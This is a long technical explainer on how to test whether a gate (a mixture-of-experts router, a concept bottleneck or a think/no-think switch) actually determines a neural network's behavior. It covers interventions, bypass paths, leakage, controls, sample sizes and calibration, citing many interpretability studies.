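# Testing whether a gate decides what a neural network does

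## What it means for a gate to decide behavior

Some neural networks contain a gate, or router, which selects or weights the computation that follows, so that different inputs can be processed differently. Engineers build many gates to save computing power by letting the network skip most of its parts on most inputs. Gates also appeal to people who want to know why a network did what it did, because a gate often has a modest number of named settings. If a gate was set to "hard question" just before the network reasoned at length, that setting may have caused the long reasoning, or it may only have changed along with the real cause. To find out which, someone has to set the gate by hand and watch what the network does.

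Many current gates sit in mixture-of-experts language models. Each mixture-of-experts layer holds many small subnetworks, called experts, and a gate called the router picks a few of them to run for each token (a word or piece of a word). *What MoE Routing Controls* (Athmaram, Rao and Ma, 2026) gives the computation. The router multiplies the token's hidden state h, the list of numbers that represents the token at that layer, by a matrix W to get one score per expert, r = Wh. The k experts with the highest scores run, and the layer outputs their weighted sum, y = Σ wⱼfⱼ(h). Here fⱼ is expert j, and its weight wⱼ is exp(rⱼ) divided by the sum of exp(r) over the selected experts. The paper's main model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has 48 layers of 128 experts and runs 8 experts per layer. Researchers often name experts after the tokens that reach them. In *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors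 for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025), for instance, the token "film" goes with weight 0.95 to an expert whose top tokens are film and movie words.

The designers of a concept bottleneck model name its concepts in advance. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) train a network to predict these concepts and then compute its answer from them. Their bird model predicts 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing color and beak shape, and uses them to pick one of 200 species. Their knee x-ray model predicts ten clinical variables, including bone spurs, and uses them to grade arthritis. If c(x) stands for the concepts predicted from input x, the answer is f(c(x)), so the input can affect the answer only through the concepts. A radiologist who thinks the model has mistaken an artifact for a bone spur can overwrite that value and see whether the grade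 changes.

The third example is the think/no-think switch of a hybrid reasoning model, which can either write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers or answer directly. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3 thinks by default. A user can turn thinking off with a flag in the message, and a developer can do so by placing an empty thinking block at the start of the model's reply. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that training has taught the model to respond directly after that empty block. The switch is in the text the model receives, not in its weights, but it acts as a gate because each of its two settings selects a different way of producing the answer.

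A hard gate passes on only a discrete choice. A soft gate passes on a continuous weight, which can carry more than the choice. Many real gates mix the two. The router above makes a discrete choice of eight experts and then attaches a continuous weight to each. A concept layer is soft if it hands on a probability of 0.83 for "bone spur" and hard if it hands on a plain yes. (The documentation of Qwen uses "hard switch" and "soft switch" for two ways of turning thinking off, which is a different distinction.)

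### Observing a gate and setting it

The causal diagram behind all three examples has three nodes: input, gate and behavior. Arrows run from the input to the gate and from the gate to behavior. A third arrow runs directly from the input to behavior and represents every bypass, meaning any path from input to behavior that avoids the gate. The input's effect through the gate is the mediated effect, and the rest is the direct effect.

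Someone who only observes the network collects the runs in which the gate was at g and computes P(B | G=g), the probability of behavior B in those runs. But those runs also share whatever in the input put the gate at g. An intervention, written do(G=g) in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets the gate to g whatever the input is and lets the rest of the network run as usual. This removes the arrow from input to gate and keeps the other two. P(B | do(G=g)) is the probability of B under this intervention.

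Such an intervention concerns only the network. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which accompanies severe arthritis but does not cause it. Overwriting "swelling" in the model can change or even correct the predicted arthritis grade, but inducing swelling in a patient's knee would not change the arthritis.

A hypothetical example shows how much the two probabilities can differ. Suppose a company runs a reasoning model with a small component that examines each question and turns thinking on or off. Half the questions are hard (D=1) and half are easy (D=0). Without intervention, the gate G always equals D, so it is open for hard questions and closed for easy ones. B=1 means that the model deliberates at length. The fourth column below gives P(B=1) for this model, which is the running example. The last two columns describe other models with the same gate but different wiring.

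| Gate | Question | Occurs without intervention | Running example | Rival: only the gate matters | Rival: the gate does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | hard | yes | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| open | easy | no | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| closed | hard | no | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| closed | easy | yes | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Observation alone gives the same two values, 0.95 and 0.05, for all three models. Even a million logged runs would not distinguish the models, because they differ only in the two rows where the gate does not match the question, and those rows occur only when someone sets the gate that way.

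### Three claims that are easy to run together

"The gate decides whether the model deliberates" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

The difference claim is that, for at least some inputs x, changing the gate changes the probability of the behavior, so P(B=1 | do(G=1), X=x) differs from P(B=1 | do(G=0), X=x). A gate can fail even this requirement while tracking behavior perfectly. Koh and colleagues describe a network that predicts concepts and the answer side by side from the same input, c ← x → y. However accurate its concept predictions are, overwriting them doesn't change the answer, because no path leads from them to it. *Router Drift Control* (2026) points out another way to fail, in mixture-of-experts models: if two experts compute the same output for a token and receive equal weights, the router can swap one for the other without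 changing the layer's output.

The sole-channel claim is that the gate alone carries the relevant information. If the gate is held fixed while the input changes in the relevant respect, behavior should stay the same. For the running example, this means P(B=1 | do(G=g), D=1) = P(B=1 | do(G=g), D=0) for both settings of the gate. The relevant information here is only what determines whether the model deliberates. The model also needs the content of the question to answer it, but the claim doesn't require the think switch to carry that content.

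In the running example, the difference claim holds but the sole-channel claim does not. Opening the gate on an easy question raises the rate of long deliberation from 5% to 90%. Yet with the gate closed, the network still deliberates at length on 30% of hard questions but only 5% of easy ones, so difficulty also affects deliberation by a route other than the gate.

Real switches show the same pattern. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that closing the switch that controls thinking in Qwen3-8B shortens its output, but that words typical of reasoning, such as "wait", still appear in its answers. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) kept the switch closed on the smaller Qwen3-4B and varied the kind of question. An AI judge found visible reasoning in 1.26% of answers to yes/no questions, 49.30% to multiple-choice questions and 99.86% to open-ended questions. The question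 sets probably differ in more than answer format, but the switch stayed closed throughout, so the rise from about 1% to nearly 100% came from the input. Qwen's documentation describes the setting as a way to "strictly disable" thinking, but the setting does not do this on open-ended questions.

The label claim is that the gate's value means what its name suggests. Suppose a gate has two settings and no bypass, so that the other two claims hold, and its open setting is called "hard question". Suppose also that nearly all the hard questions in training were long, and that the gate opens for any question over a hundred words. The label will look right on test questions similar to those in training. But the gate will stay closed for a difficult integral that fits on one line, and open for an easy question with a long preamble. The gate decides behavior in both cases, but someone who reads "hard"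 in the log would be wrong about why the gate opened.

Wrong labels turn up in practice too. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) examined which parts of the input drive each learned concept and found nothing there that matched the concept's meaning. Athmaram and colleagues built an "expert path" for each of several topics from the experts to which the router most often sends that topic's words, then added a fixed bonus to those experts' router scores. Adding the bonus to the "nature" path lowered the log-odds of nature words by 0.40 and raised those of religion words by 1.67. The experts on that path clearly affect the output, but "nature" is a poor description of their effect.

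A gate can also have accurate labels but no effect, as can happen in the side-by-side network c ← x → y. Which claim matters depends on the use. Someone who wants to save computation by closing the gate on some questions can often accept a partial effect. Someone who wants an off switch needs the sole-channel claim, and an auditor who reads gate settings as explanations needs the label claim as well.

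### The usual ways around a gate

Leakage is information that reaches later computation when, under the gate's stated role, it should not. Some of it travels on paths that the designers built in deliberately. Four kinds of bypass are common enough to look for in any network.

Residual connections are the most common path around a gate. In a transformer, each layer adds its output y to its input h, so the next hidden state is h + y. A router controls only y, so everything that earlier layers put into h goes forward whichever experts run. Some concept models include a similar path by design. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) writes it as f(ĉ, ψ(x)), where ĉ is the predicted concepts and ψ(x) is an unconstrained representation of the input that the last stage can use alongside them. Designers add this path because concept lists are rarely complete,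 and a model confined to an incomplete list loses accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign for this reason. This is a fair defense of the model as a predictor, but it doesn't support reading the concepts as the whole reason for an answer.

Some mixture-of-experts models also contain shared experts, which run on every token, so the input can affect the output through them whatever the router selects. When Athmaram and colleagues promoted a "religion" path in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the probability of religion words rose to about seven times what a random path gave. They saw no effect from the same intervention in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has shared experts. They suspect the shared experts are part of the explanation, but the models also differ in size and training data, so this remains a guess.

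Cached states of earlier tokens are easier to overlook. A language model writes one token at a time, reusing intermediate results stored for the tokens it has already processed. If a tester fixes a gate only from the first word of the answer onward, the network has already processed the question with the gate at its natural setting, and the stored results may still carry whatever the test was meant to block. Text that the model has already written can carry an effect forward in much the same way. Athmaram and colleagues took a colon from Python code and forced it onto the expert path that colons take in clock times, which made the model write digits instead of code. Forcing the path on every generated token gave text that was 79% digits, compared with 8.5% without forcing. Forcing it on only the first four tokens and then releasing the router still gave 60%, mostly because of the digits the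 model had already written.

The exact weight of a soft gate is the last of the four. If a gate's stated role is to choose an expert, the weight on that expert is a second signal in addition to the choice. Athmaram and colleagues forced the same "religion" expert into the selected set at different weights. At a weight of 0.42, close to what a top-ranked expert normally gets, religion words became 3.45 times as likely as in the unmodified model. At 0.125, the effect was gone even though the same expert was selected.

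In concept models, the weight can hold information about something other than its concept. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, trained small networks on two yes/no concepts, where the answer was "yes" if either concept was true. When the concept layer was soft and training put little pressure on getting the concepts right, the number representing the first concept strongly predicted both the second concept and the answer. They also describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. Treatment depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts, so training can encode that information in the decimals of "tumor grade". A doctor who then corrects the grade also overwrites the information about spread, with effects unrelated to grade.

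Whether this is a bypass or a wrong label depends on what counts as the gate. If the gate is the yes or no, the decimals are a path around it, and the sole-channel claim fails. If the gate is the full number, there is no bypass, but the label claim fails because the number means more than "tumor grade". Either definition works, but a tester has to choose one before measuring anything.

### What the wiring can guarantee

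Replacing the decimals with a plain yes or no is one of the remedies that *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) lists for leakage. It helps because a hard gate has a limited capacity. Suppose a gate has k settings and the input reaches behavior by no other path. Write I(X;B) for the mutual information between input and behavior, which measures in bits how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and H(G) for the entropy of the gate, the uncertainty about its setting. Then

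I(X;B) ≤ I(X;G) ≤ H(G) ≤ log2(k).

The first step holds because later processing cannot restore information about the input that the gate's value lacks. The last step holds because a variable with k possible values has at most log2(k) bits of entropy, a maximum it reaches only when all the values are equally likely. A gate with two settings therefore passes at most one bit each time the network sets it. If the gate is fixed at one value, k is 1 and the gate passes log2(1) = 0 bits, so any remaining dependence of behavior on the input must come through a bypass. The 0.30 and the 0.05 in the running example are therefore enough to show that a bypass exists.

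One bit is a tight limit, but hard gates can often pass much more. The bird model's 112 yes-or-no concepts could pass up to 112 bits if they were hard, while naming one of 200 species takes fewer than 8. Routers can pass even more. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, calculate the limit for gpt-oss-20b, which selects 4 of 32 experts in each of 24 layers. There are 35,960 ways to choose 4 from 32, so each layer can pass about 15.1 bits and the whole stack at most 363 bits per token. They lower this limit to 206 bits by accounting for how often different expert sets actually occur. Identifying one token in the model's vocabulary of about 200,000 takes fewer than 18 bits. Nuriyev and Kulp then trained a decoder given only which experts had run, without weights or hidden states, and it recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages,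 so a router that people describe as picking a topic can carry nearly the whole text.

The bound also limits only the amount of information, not its content. A jointly trained network could use a yes-or-no concept to encode the answer to a different yes-or-no question. Parisini and colleagues therefore call a concept model hard only if its concepts are binary and the stage that predicts them is trained separately from the stage that uses them, so that training on the final task cannot affect the concepts. By their definition, a model that meets both conditions cannot leak.

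If the wiring leaves no path around a gate, no input can bypass it, which is more than any test could establish. A tester who fixes the gate and finds no bypass in ten thousand questions has learned only about those questions and others like them, and a rare phrase in another question may still get through. A flag in the prompt can't rule out a bypass the way wiring can, because the model processes the flag and the question together with the same weights. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) argues for building the direct-answer mode into the architecture, after finding that a no-think flag did not give Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model without a switch, a direct-answer mode.

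In computer security, this requirement is called noninterference. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines one group of users as not interfering with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. To test this formally, one deletes the first group's commands from the history and checks that the second group's outputs stay exactly the same. Under the sole-channel claim, the relevant part of the input does not interfere with behavior when the gate is held fixed. Noninterference is defined over pairs of runs, so inspecting a single run, however closely, cannot confirm it.

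Goguen and Meseguer also gave a rule for two groups that may communicate only through a named channel, which is even closer to the case of a gate. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, uses the example of a device that encrypts messages before they enter a network. The body of each message goes through the encryption unit, while the header, which the network's switches must be able to read, goes through a separate component called the bypass. The policy is that no third path exists. Rushby reports that the 1982 formula for such policies was incorrect, and that a sound one had to consider everything that happens after an action, through to the output. An earlier method removed the permitted channels and tried to prove that the remaining parts were isolated, much as a tester fixes a gate and looks for what still gets through. That method also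 had a subtle flaw. Later events matter in language models too, because a gate's setting at one token can affect text hundreds of tokens further on.

Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, built a mixture-of-experts language model with noninterference, meaning that the output doesn't depend on training data the user isn't permitted to use. They divided the training data into security domains, trained one expert on each, and let the gate choose only among the experts that the user had permission to use. They had to restrict the gate as well, because a gate that learns from all the data can reveal some of it through its choice of experts. The design added at most 1.9% to the running time. The guarantee covers only the training data. The user's prompt still reaches every active expert, and the design doesn't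 stop it from affecting behavior by paths other than the gate.

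## Preparing the test: readouts, controls and sample size

Most gates are wired in a way that doesn't rule out a bypass, so most claims about a gate need a test. The easiest evidence to collect is the gate's log, which records how often each expert runs and with what weight. Engineers who shrink mixture-of-experts models already use these statistics to rank the experts, then delete the lowest-ranked ones and retrain the rest. They assume that an expert the router uses often or weights heavily does more important work.

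Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested this assumption on OLMoE-1B-7B, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They computed four statistics for each expert: how often the router selects it, its average routing weight when selected, the average size of its output, and how much its activations vary. In five layers of each model, they sampled 200 token positions per statistic. At each position they removed the running expert that ranked highest on the statistic and recorded how much worse the model predicted the next token. Then they did the same with the lowest-ranked running expert. If the statistic predicts importance, removing the highest-ranked expert should worsen the prediction more.

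Four statistics, five layers and three models give 60 comparisons. The effect size was Cohen's d, here the average difference between the two removals divided by the standard deviation of that difference. It stayed below 0.23 in all 60. A d of 0.23 means roughly that the higher-ranked expert mattered more at 59% of positions, where chance would give 50%. No comparison met the audit's standard of significance, which required two statistical tests to agree after a correction for making many comparisons. (The abstract by Engmann and colleagues on the conference website gives the limit as 0.17, but the paper's tables include a value of 0.222.)

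Redundancy explains much of this. In the early and middle layers of OLMoE, removing seven of the eight running experts raised the loss by at most 0.083 nats on average, which is about an 8% fall in the probability of the correct next token. When almost any expert can be removed with so little effect, there is little difference between experts for a ranking to predict.

The audit shows that these statistics are too weak to replace an intervention, but not that they predict nothing. The effect was positive in 44 of the 60 comparisons, and in 14 of 15 for output size. This looks more like a small real effect than none, although the comparisons overlap too much to count as independent. Engmann and colleagues argue that their test was sensitive enough because another quantity, the routing weight at the token itself, predicted importance in OLMoE's last layer (d = 0.231). But that result fails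 their own two-test rule, since the second test gave p = 0.019 against a threshold of 0.01, and the same quantity predicted nothing reliably in the other two models. With 200 positions and the corrected threshold, a comparison had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if d was about 0.27 or more.

### What to decide before the first run

If a tester tries several layers, prompts and scoring rules and then reports the combination that worked, the result is weak evidence. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) guards against this by dividing the questions into three sets: one for developing the method, one for settling details such as which layer to change, and one for the final test, which is analysed only once. The same division works for testing gates. Testers should write down four decisions before anyone looks at the final set.

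The tester first chooses which of the three claims to test, because each needs a different experiment. To test the difference claim, the tester changes the gate and keeps the question the same, while the sole-channel claim needs the reverse, a fixed gate and different questions. The label claim needs questions that separate the label from its most likely alternative. For example, short hard questions and long easy ones separate difficulty from length.

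The tester should next describe the population of input questions and draw the test questions from it at random, because the result will hold only for questions like those tested.

The difference in log-probability between two possible next tokens is a sensitive readout that detects very small shifts, including some that leave the written text unchanged. The text itself is a coarser readout, but most claims about behavior are about the text. The test also needs a fixed scoring rule. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule that extracts a final answer from a model's output. Measured accuracy on a set of math problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6%, though the output was identical.

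For a sole-channel test, the readout should also count changes input by input, because changes in opposite directions cancel in an average. Singh compared two compressed versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 math problems. Their accuracies differed by only 0.58 percentage points, but 9.1% of the problems were answered correctly by the first version alone and 8.5% by the second alone.

The last decision is how large an effect must be to count. Long deliberation on 5% of questions may be acceptable if the gate is meant to save computation, but even 0.1% may be too many if it is meant as an off switch. Choosing this threshold after seeing the results makes it easy to pick one they satisfy.

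### Controls

Changing a gate can alter behavior for reasons unrelated to what the gate represents. In the simplest control, the tester records the gate's value in a run and writes the same value back into that run. The output should stay the same, apart from rounding. If it changes, the test software is at fault, perhaps because it writes to the wrong layer or token. But software that writes nothing would also pass, so the tester must confirm separately that writing a different value takes effect. Engmann and colleagues, for instance, checked that removing an expert had a larger effect at a token where that expert was running than at one where it wasn't.

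Almost any large enough change to a network's internal state will alter its output. To rule out this explanation, the tester makes a random change of equal size in the same place. Matching the size takes care. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements were true, then removed small sets of features (learned directions in the model's internal state). Removing 16 features that two rankings both marked as important changed 12.1% of the answers, while removing 16 random ones changed 0.8%. This comparison matches the number of features but not the size of the change, because most features are inactive on any given input and removing random ones may do almost nothing. A better comparison is with 16 features from the top of one ranking alone. Removing those took away more of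 the internal state (13.9% of its magnitude, against 5.7% for the features both rankings marked) but changed only 6.1% of the answers.

A random change can still be too weak a control when the intervention is fitted to data, as it may be when a tester has to learn a soft gate's settings from examples. Eftekharizadeh added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had chosen a certain wrong option, then fitted a direction in the model's internal state that tracked which option the sentence named. In one model, editing the state along this direction as the model explained its answer shifted its next-word probabilities more than editing along a random direction of similar geometry. But a direction fitted in the same way to shuffled option labels produced 61 to 76% of that effect, so most of the effect did not depend on which option the sentence named.

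The tester can use a random gate setting to check whether any unusual setting would have the same effect. With a router, the tester forces randomly chosen experts to run at the same weights, much as Athmaram and colleagues compared their "religion" path with random paths. If the gate has only two settings, there is no third one to choose at random. The tester can instead toss a coin for each question to decide whether the gate opens, which makes the setting independent of the question.

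A gate value taken from a donor run may differ from the receiver's own value in many ways at once. A matched donor shares the property under test with the receiver. If the receiver is a hard question, the matched donor is another hard question, preferably of the same length. If the matched donor's gate value changes behavior as much as an easy question's does, the change comes from inserting another run's value, not from the difference in difficulty.

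The output also has to stay coherent. If forcing the gate open makes the model repeat one word for two thousand tokens, the repetition would count as long deliberation in a readout based on length. Tiwari and colleagues counted an effect in their deception experiment only if the model still answered "True" or "False", which it always did. That check doesn't rule out a general push toward the word "False", which could also explain why 86 of the 90 changed answers in one set of 800 statements went from "True" to "False". A tester should read some of the outputs as well as count them.

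### How many trials

In the running example, a closed gate still allows long deliberation on 30% of hard questions and 5% of easy ones. To detect a difference between two rates p₁ and p₂, a tester needs about this many questions in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For 0.30 against 0.05, the formula gives about 32 questions per group. A weaker bypass, with 0.07 against 0.05, requires about 2,200 per group. When the same question can run under both conditions, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends analyzing the difference question by question. This usually requires fewer questions because it removes the variation in difficulty between questions.

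A test with 32 questions per group would nearly always miss the weaker bypass, so a non-significant result is not evidence that nothing leaks. A tester who wants to claim there is no leak has to state how large a leak the data can exclude.

In the simplest case, the tester fixes the gate, changes the difficulty of the question, and sees no change in behavior in n independent trials. The 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate of change, p, is then the solution to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is about 3/n. So the true rate could still be as high as about 1% after 300 trials with no changes, or about 0.1% after 3,000. The usual formula for the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), is useless here because it gives zero when the observed rate of zero is substituted for p.

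If long deliberation sometimes happens for unrelated reasons, the tester can't expect a rate of zero and needs an equivalence test. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes the standard version. The researcher first chooses the smallest difference that would matter, then checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between minus and plus that amount. The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each at 5%.

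Suppose the true rate of long deliberation with the gate closed is 5% on both hard and easy questions, and the tester wants to show that the two rates differ by less than two percentage points. For 80% power, this requires (1.645 + 1.282)² × (0.0475 + 0.0475) / 0.02², or about 2,030 questions per group. The 1.282 replaces the earlier 0.84 because both one-sided tests have to succeed. Singh uses 0.84 in a similar formula, which gives 60% power instead of the stated 80% when the true difference is zero.

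Two designs can differ significantly and still be equivalent within a chosen margin. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, trained language models with five router designs and compared how well they predicted text. All ten pairs passed an equivalence test with a margin of 0.03 in loss, although six of them differed significantly. A larger standard router beat the best of the five by 0.033, so the measurement could detect a difference about the size of the margin.

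Readers may disagree with a tester's choice of margin. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting the smallest margin the data would support. A test of a gate could likewise report that "the difference is at most 1.4 points", and each reader could compare that figure with what their own use requires.

### Why tokens from one text are not independent

All these numbers are valid only if the trials are independent. Tokens from the same text aren't independent, because they share a topic and a style, and a language model computes each one from those before it. A bypass that affects one token will probably affect the next few as well. If it affects none of the first hundred tokens in a text, the second hundred add little evidence.

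*GYROval* (2026) gives a standard correction from survey research. The effective number of trials is the actual number divided by 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of trials per text and ρ is the correlation between trials within a text. For example, 3,000 tokens from 30 texts with a correlation of 0.1 give a divisor of 10.9 and about 275 effective trials. Zero changes would then exclude only rates above about 1.1%, rather than the 0.1% that would apply if the tokens were independent. Because ρ can't be estimated from a result of zero changes, the safe choice is to count each text as one trial. Zero changes in 30 texts then shows only that fewer than about 9.5% of such texts contain any change.

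The correction is often large. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 after allowing for shared passages and 0.44 before. When the counts are not zero, a tester can use clustered resampling, which means drawing whole texts at random with replacement, recomputing the result, and repeating this thousands of times to see how much the result varies. The software library *evalci* (2026) does this automatically. Clustered resampling can still understate the uncertainty when there are few texts, and about 50 is a common minimum for clustered methods. Engmann and colleagues resampled individual token positions, so their intervals may be too narrow if many of those positions came from the same articles.

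### Calibration on models with a known answer

A test for leaks should detect any leak that exists and report none where there is none. A readout that never changes would meet the second requirement but miss every leak. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a physics test of whether a simplified description of a system can predict its own future. A description that sets everything to zero passed for 124 of 129 chaotic systems. Sensitivity alone is not enough either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists many methods that find plausible explanations even in networks with random weights. A tester should therefore try the whole procedure on at least two models, one with a deliberately planted bypass and one with none.

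Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) did this with a router in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*. Each of their networks takes three handwritten digits as input. One digit, the pointer, determines which of the other two decides the answer. A small subnetwork reduces the pointer to a single number. In 15 of the 18 networks, the router uses this number to choose between the other digits. In the other three, the router bypasses the number and reads the pointer through a separate subnetwork, so changing the number has no effect. These three networks were 100% accurate on ordinary images.

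The method under test starts with a set of candidate explanations and runs interventions for which they predict different outcomes. It discards candidates whose predictions are wrong and stops when the remaining ones predict the same outcome for every permitted intervention. In networks without a bypass, its conclusions were correct in all 1,728 runs in which the true explanation was among the candidates. In networks with a bypass, 97% of runs ended in a false conclusion when the method could set the pointer's number directly and the permitted interventions were large. Every candidate included the assumption that the number controlled the router, so the method did not select interventions to test it. Twenty randomly chosen interventions exposed 69% of the false conclusions. A tester should therefore reserve some trials for random interventions, including ones whose outcome seems obvious.

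Planted pathways can also show which kinds of fault a test will miss. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. These pathways are inactive on every ordinary test prompt and switch on only when an intervention pushes the model into an unusual internal state. The intervention can then produce the expected answer by a route the model never normally uses. To detect this, Liu and Chen confine later neurons to their usual ranges and measure how much of the effect disappears. The method flagged 80 to 94% of these false successes when individual neurons left their usual range, but at most 2.6% when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. In the unmodified models, it flagged at most 0.8% of successes from standard interventions. This low figure is good evidence against the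 first kind of hidden pathway but almost none against the second.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes InterpBench, a ready-made collection of small transformers with known answers. Its makers translate a known program into a network's weights, then retrain the network while penalizing contributions from parts that the program doesn't use. The penalty makes those contributions small but doesn't guarantee that they are zero, so a model whose wiring leaves no path around the gate is a safer example of no leak.

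For the running example, a tester could train copies of the model to deliberate at length, with the gate closed, on 5% of easy questions and on 30%, 10% or 7% of hard ones. The smallest difference that the test reliably detects is its actual sensitivity. The copy with no leak would deliberate at length on a random 5% of questions, whatever their difficulty. Testing it gives the rate of false alarms and a baseline for any leakage score, since some scores are above zero even when nothing leaks.

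### Rare inputs and later versions

Even a well-calibrated test will probably miss a rare phrase that makes the network bypass the gate. If the phrase appears in one question in a million, a random sample of 3,000 questions has a 0.3% chance of including it. Averaging over the sampled inputs can also hide much more common exceptions. When Engmann and colleagues removed seven of the eight running experts in OLMoE's last layer, the median rise in loss was under 0.02 nats. At the worst-affected 5% of positions, the rise was at least 2.6 nats, meaning the probability of the correct next token fell about fourteenfold or more. A tester worried about rare inputs has to search for them directly, for example by looking for questions that change behavior while the gate stays fixed.

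The result also applies only to the version of the model tested. Further training can change both the gate and the paths around it, so the tester must repeat the test afterward. The tester should also repeat it after compression. Singh compared two compressed versions of the same model, and on more than a sixth of the problems, one was right and the other wrong.

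## Clamping the gate

Clamping a gate means performing the intervention do(G=g) on a real network. It is the most direct test of a gate, but the result depends on where in the gate the tester intervenes, what value they set, and which layers and tokens they choose.

### Choosing the intervention

In a mixture-of-experts layer, a tester can step in at any stage of the router's computation.

| What the tester sets | How | What else changes |
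|---|---|---|
| Scores | Add a constant to one expert's score | The expert gets a larger weight than usual, and the other experts' weights shrink |
| Selection | Put an expert into the selected set at a chosen weight | Another expert drops out |
| Weights | Keep the selected experts and change their weights | If the weights must sum to one, raising one lowers the rest |
| Gated output | Replace the layer's whole output | The layer also loses whatever its experts computed about the content of the input |

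Replacing a layer's output tests the layer more than the gate. The closest test of a claim about which experts run is to set the selection of experts while keeping their weights normal. A think/no-think switch gives the tester fewer options, because they can only add or leave out the text that sets it.

The value should be one that the gate takes without intervention, preferably one recorded from a real run. (In concept bottleneck models, testers usually set a concept to its true value.)

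The choice of layers matters because a model can have many routers. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has one in each of its 48 layers. If a tester clamps only the router in layer 20, the later routers receive an altered hidden state and may select different experts. Those later changes are part of layer 20's effect, but testing a claim about routing as a whole requires clamping every router.

The clamp should normally start at the first token of the question, so that no state stored under the natural setting affects later tokens. In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) define their clamp precisely enough to copy. They built a small language model whose modules exchange information only through one shared channel. Their "off" setting replaces everything a module receives from the channel with zeros, in every round of computation and at every token, including the one that ends the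 answer. The modules' memories, updates and output run as before.

With these choices made, the tester does the following:

1. Run every question without intervention, and record the gate value and the behavior.
2. Write each recorded gate value back and confirm that the output stays the same.
3. Run every question at every gate value, including values the gate would not have chosen for it.
4. Score all the outputs with one fixed rule, and average the scores for each combination of gate value and question type.

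### Two readings of one table

For the running example, the finished table looks like this:

| | Hard question | Easy question | Hard minus easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate open | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Gate closed | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Open minus closed | 0.65 | 0.85 | |

Reading down a column tests the difference claim: the effect of opening the gate is 0.65 on hard questions and 0.85 on easy ones. Reading across a row tests the sole-channel claim: the effect of difficulty is 0.25 with the gate closed and 0.05 with it open. (How these effects add up to the observed difference of 0.90 is a separate problem, since each of them has two sizes.)

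Comparing down a column is cleaner than comparing across a row because the same questions appear on both sides. Across a row, the hard questions may also be longer or cover different topics. Writing pairs of questions that differ in little besides difficulty helps, such as a multiplication problem with two-digit numbers and another with five-digit numbers.

With the gate open, easy questions already produce long deliberation 90% of the time, which leaves little room for hard ones to increase it. The small effect in the top row therefore doesn't mean that the bypass shuts when the gate opens. The odds of long deliberation are 8.1 times as high for hard questions as for easy ones with the gate closed, and still 2.1 times as high with it open. With 200 questions of each type, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in rates would run from about 0.18 to 0.32 with the gate closed, and would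 just include zero with it open. A tester should therefore look for a bypass at a gate setting where the behavior is neither almost certain nor almost absent.

### Forcing expert paths in a real router

Athmaram and colleagues clamped the gate in Qwen3-30B-A3B by adding a constant, usually 8, to the router's score for one expert per layer in a band of layers. This forced an expert path, while the router still chose the other seven experts in each layer. As a control, they added the same constant to the score of one randomly chosen expert per layer.

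Their clearest result came from forcing the clock-time path, which made the model write digits in place of Python code. The share of digits in the output rose from 0.087 to 0.792. They report a 44-fold increase because they compare this with forcing a random path, which gave 0.018. But 0.018 is only about a fifth of the normal share, so forcing any path disturbs the output. Compared with the unmodified model, the increase is about ninefold. This is still a large effect, although much of the output was digit strings like "188108824081", which aren't clock times.

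Topics behaved differently. On neutral prompts such as "Let me tell you about", the probability of religion words rose sevenfold, but only from about 0.1% to 0.8%, and the generated text hardly changed. The rise did not come from repeating the words used to build the path, because those were Chinese and the readout was English. On a second word list, not used to build the path, the rise was 12.4-fold. The probability of money words rose to 3.6 times the random path's, but they stayed at about 1% of the text. In a test of nine topics, religion and money responded strongly, law weakly and the other six not reliably.

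Whether this gate matters depends on the readout. Athmaram and colleagues suggest that formats reach the text because they reinforce themselves, and the runs with only four forced tokens support this. They have no comparable test for topics, so the other half of the explanation, that topic words don't reinforce themselves, remains a hypothesis.

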